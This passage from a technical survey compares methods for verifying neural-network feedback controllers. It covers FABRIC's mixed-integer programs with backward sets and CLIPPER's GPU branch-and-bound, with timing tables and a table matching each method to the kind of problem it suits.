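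In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use such programs for nonlinear plants. They enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear surfaces over a triangulated grid, then minimise and maximise every state coordinate to get a box. If a search runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser bound.

FABRIC also shortens the forward tube by working backwards from the end. To prove that the system avoids an obstacle, it computes a set containing every state from which the system could hit the obstacle in the last few steps, and checks that the forward set does not intersect it. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it computes a set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal, and checks that the forward set lies inside it.

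The times below are for the largest controllers tested. Forward analysis proves both properties in one run, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | States | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

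For both properties together, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the car but took about twice as long on the aircraft. It was also slower on the cart, where forward analysis takes only seconds. The backward sets themselves improved much more consistently on the harder systems. Akinwande and colleagues recompute each set repeatedly, using the previous result as the search region. This reduced the volume on the aircraft from 25,700 to 125.

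If an ellipsoidal tube loses too much accuracy in its last two steps, an analyst can use a backward set for the obstacle instead of computing those steps. The analyst must then check that the ellipsoid at the last forward step misses the backward set and that the earlier ellipsoids miss the obstacle.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) acknowledge in *Closing the Loop* that mixed-integer programs do not scale to large networks. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, replaces the integer solver with bound propagation on graphics processors. It represents all the time steps as one graph, which preserves the links between a state and its successors. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or a region of the state space, and processes many of the resulting subproblems in parallel.

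CLIPPER fits a nonlinear plant into this scheme by bounding each function with one plane above it and one below. For any slope a, the plane aᵀx + β lies above the enclosure if β is the largest value of U(p) − aᵀp over the grid points p, where U(p) is the upper bound at p. For example, the line x bounds x² from above between 0 and 1, with a largest error of 0.25. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and using the best line on each half cuts the largest error to a quarter of that, 0.0625. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier verifiers for nonlinear closed loops.

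### Which method suits which problem

None of these studies compares minimum-volume ellipsoids with mixed-integer programs or SDP-CROWN on the same closed loop, so the choices below are based on how each method loses accuracy and on the running times above.

| Situation | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Linear plant, few states, up to about a hundred neurons | Ellipsoids from the full SDP |
| Ellipsoids loose after a single step | Tighter neuron bounds, then product constraints, then splitting |
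| Single steps tight, but the tube keeps growing | Two steps per program, and an objective that favours the final limit's direction |
| Some ellipsoid around the samples meets the limits, but the smallest one does not | The limits as constraints in the SDP |
| No ellipsoid around the samples meets the limits | Half-space bounds, alone or intersected with the ellipsoid |
| Obstacle inside the bend of a curved reachable set | Separate tubes from a split starting set, or a mixed-integer program |
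| Certificate passes only without model error | More data, or an error bound that varies with the state |
| Two or three states and a need for fast answers | Linear bounds on many cells |
| Thousands of neurons and a ball or ellipsoid of inputs | SDP-CROWN |
| Nonlinear plant, few states, small ReLU controller | Mixed-integer program, with backward sets if the forward run takes more than a few minutes |
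| Nonlinear plant and a larger controller | Branch and bound with linear bounds, as in CLIPPER |
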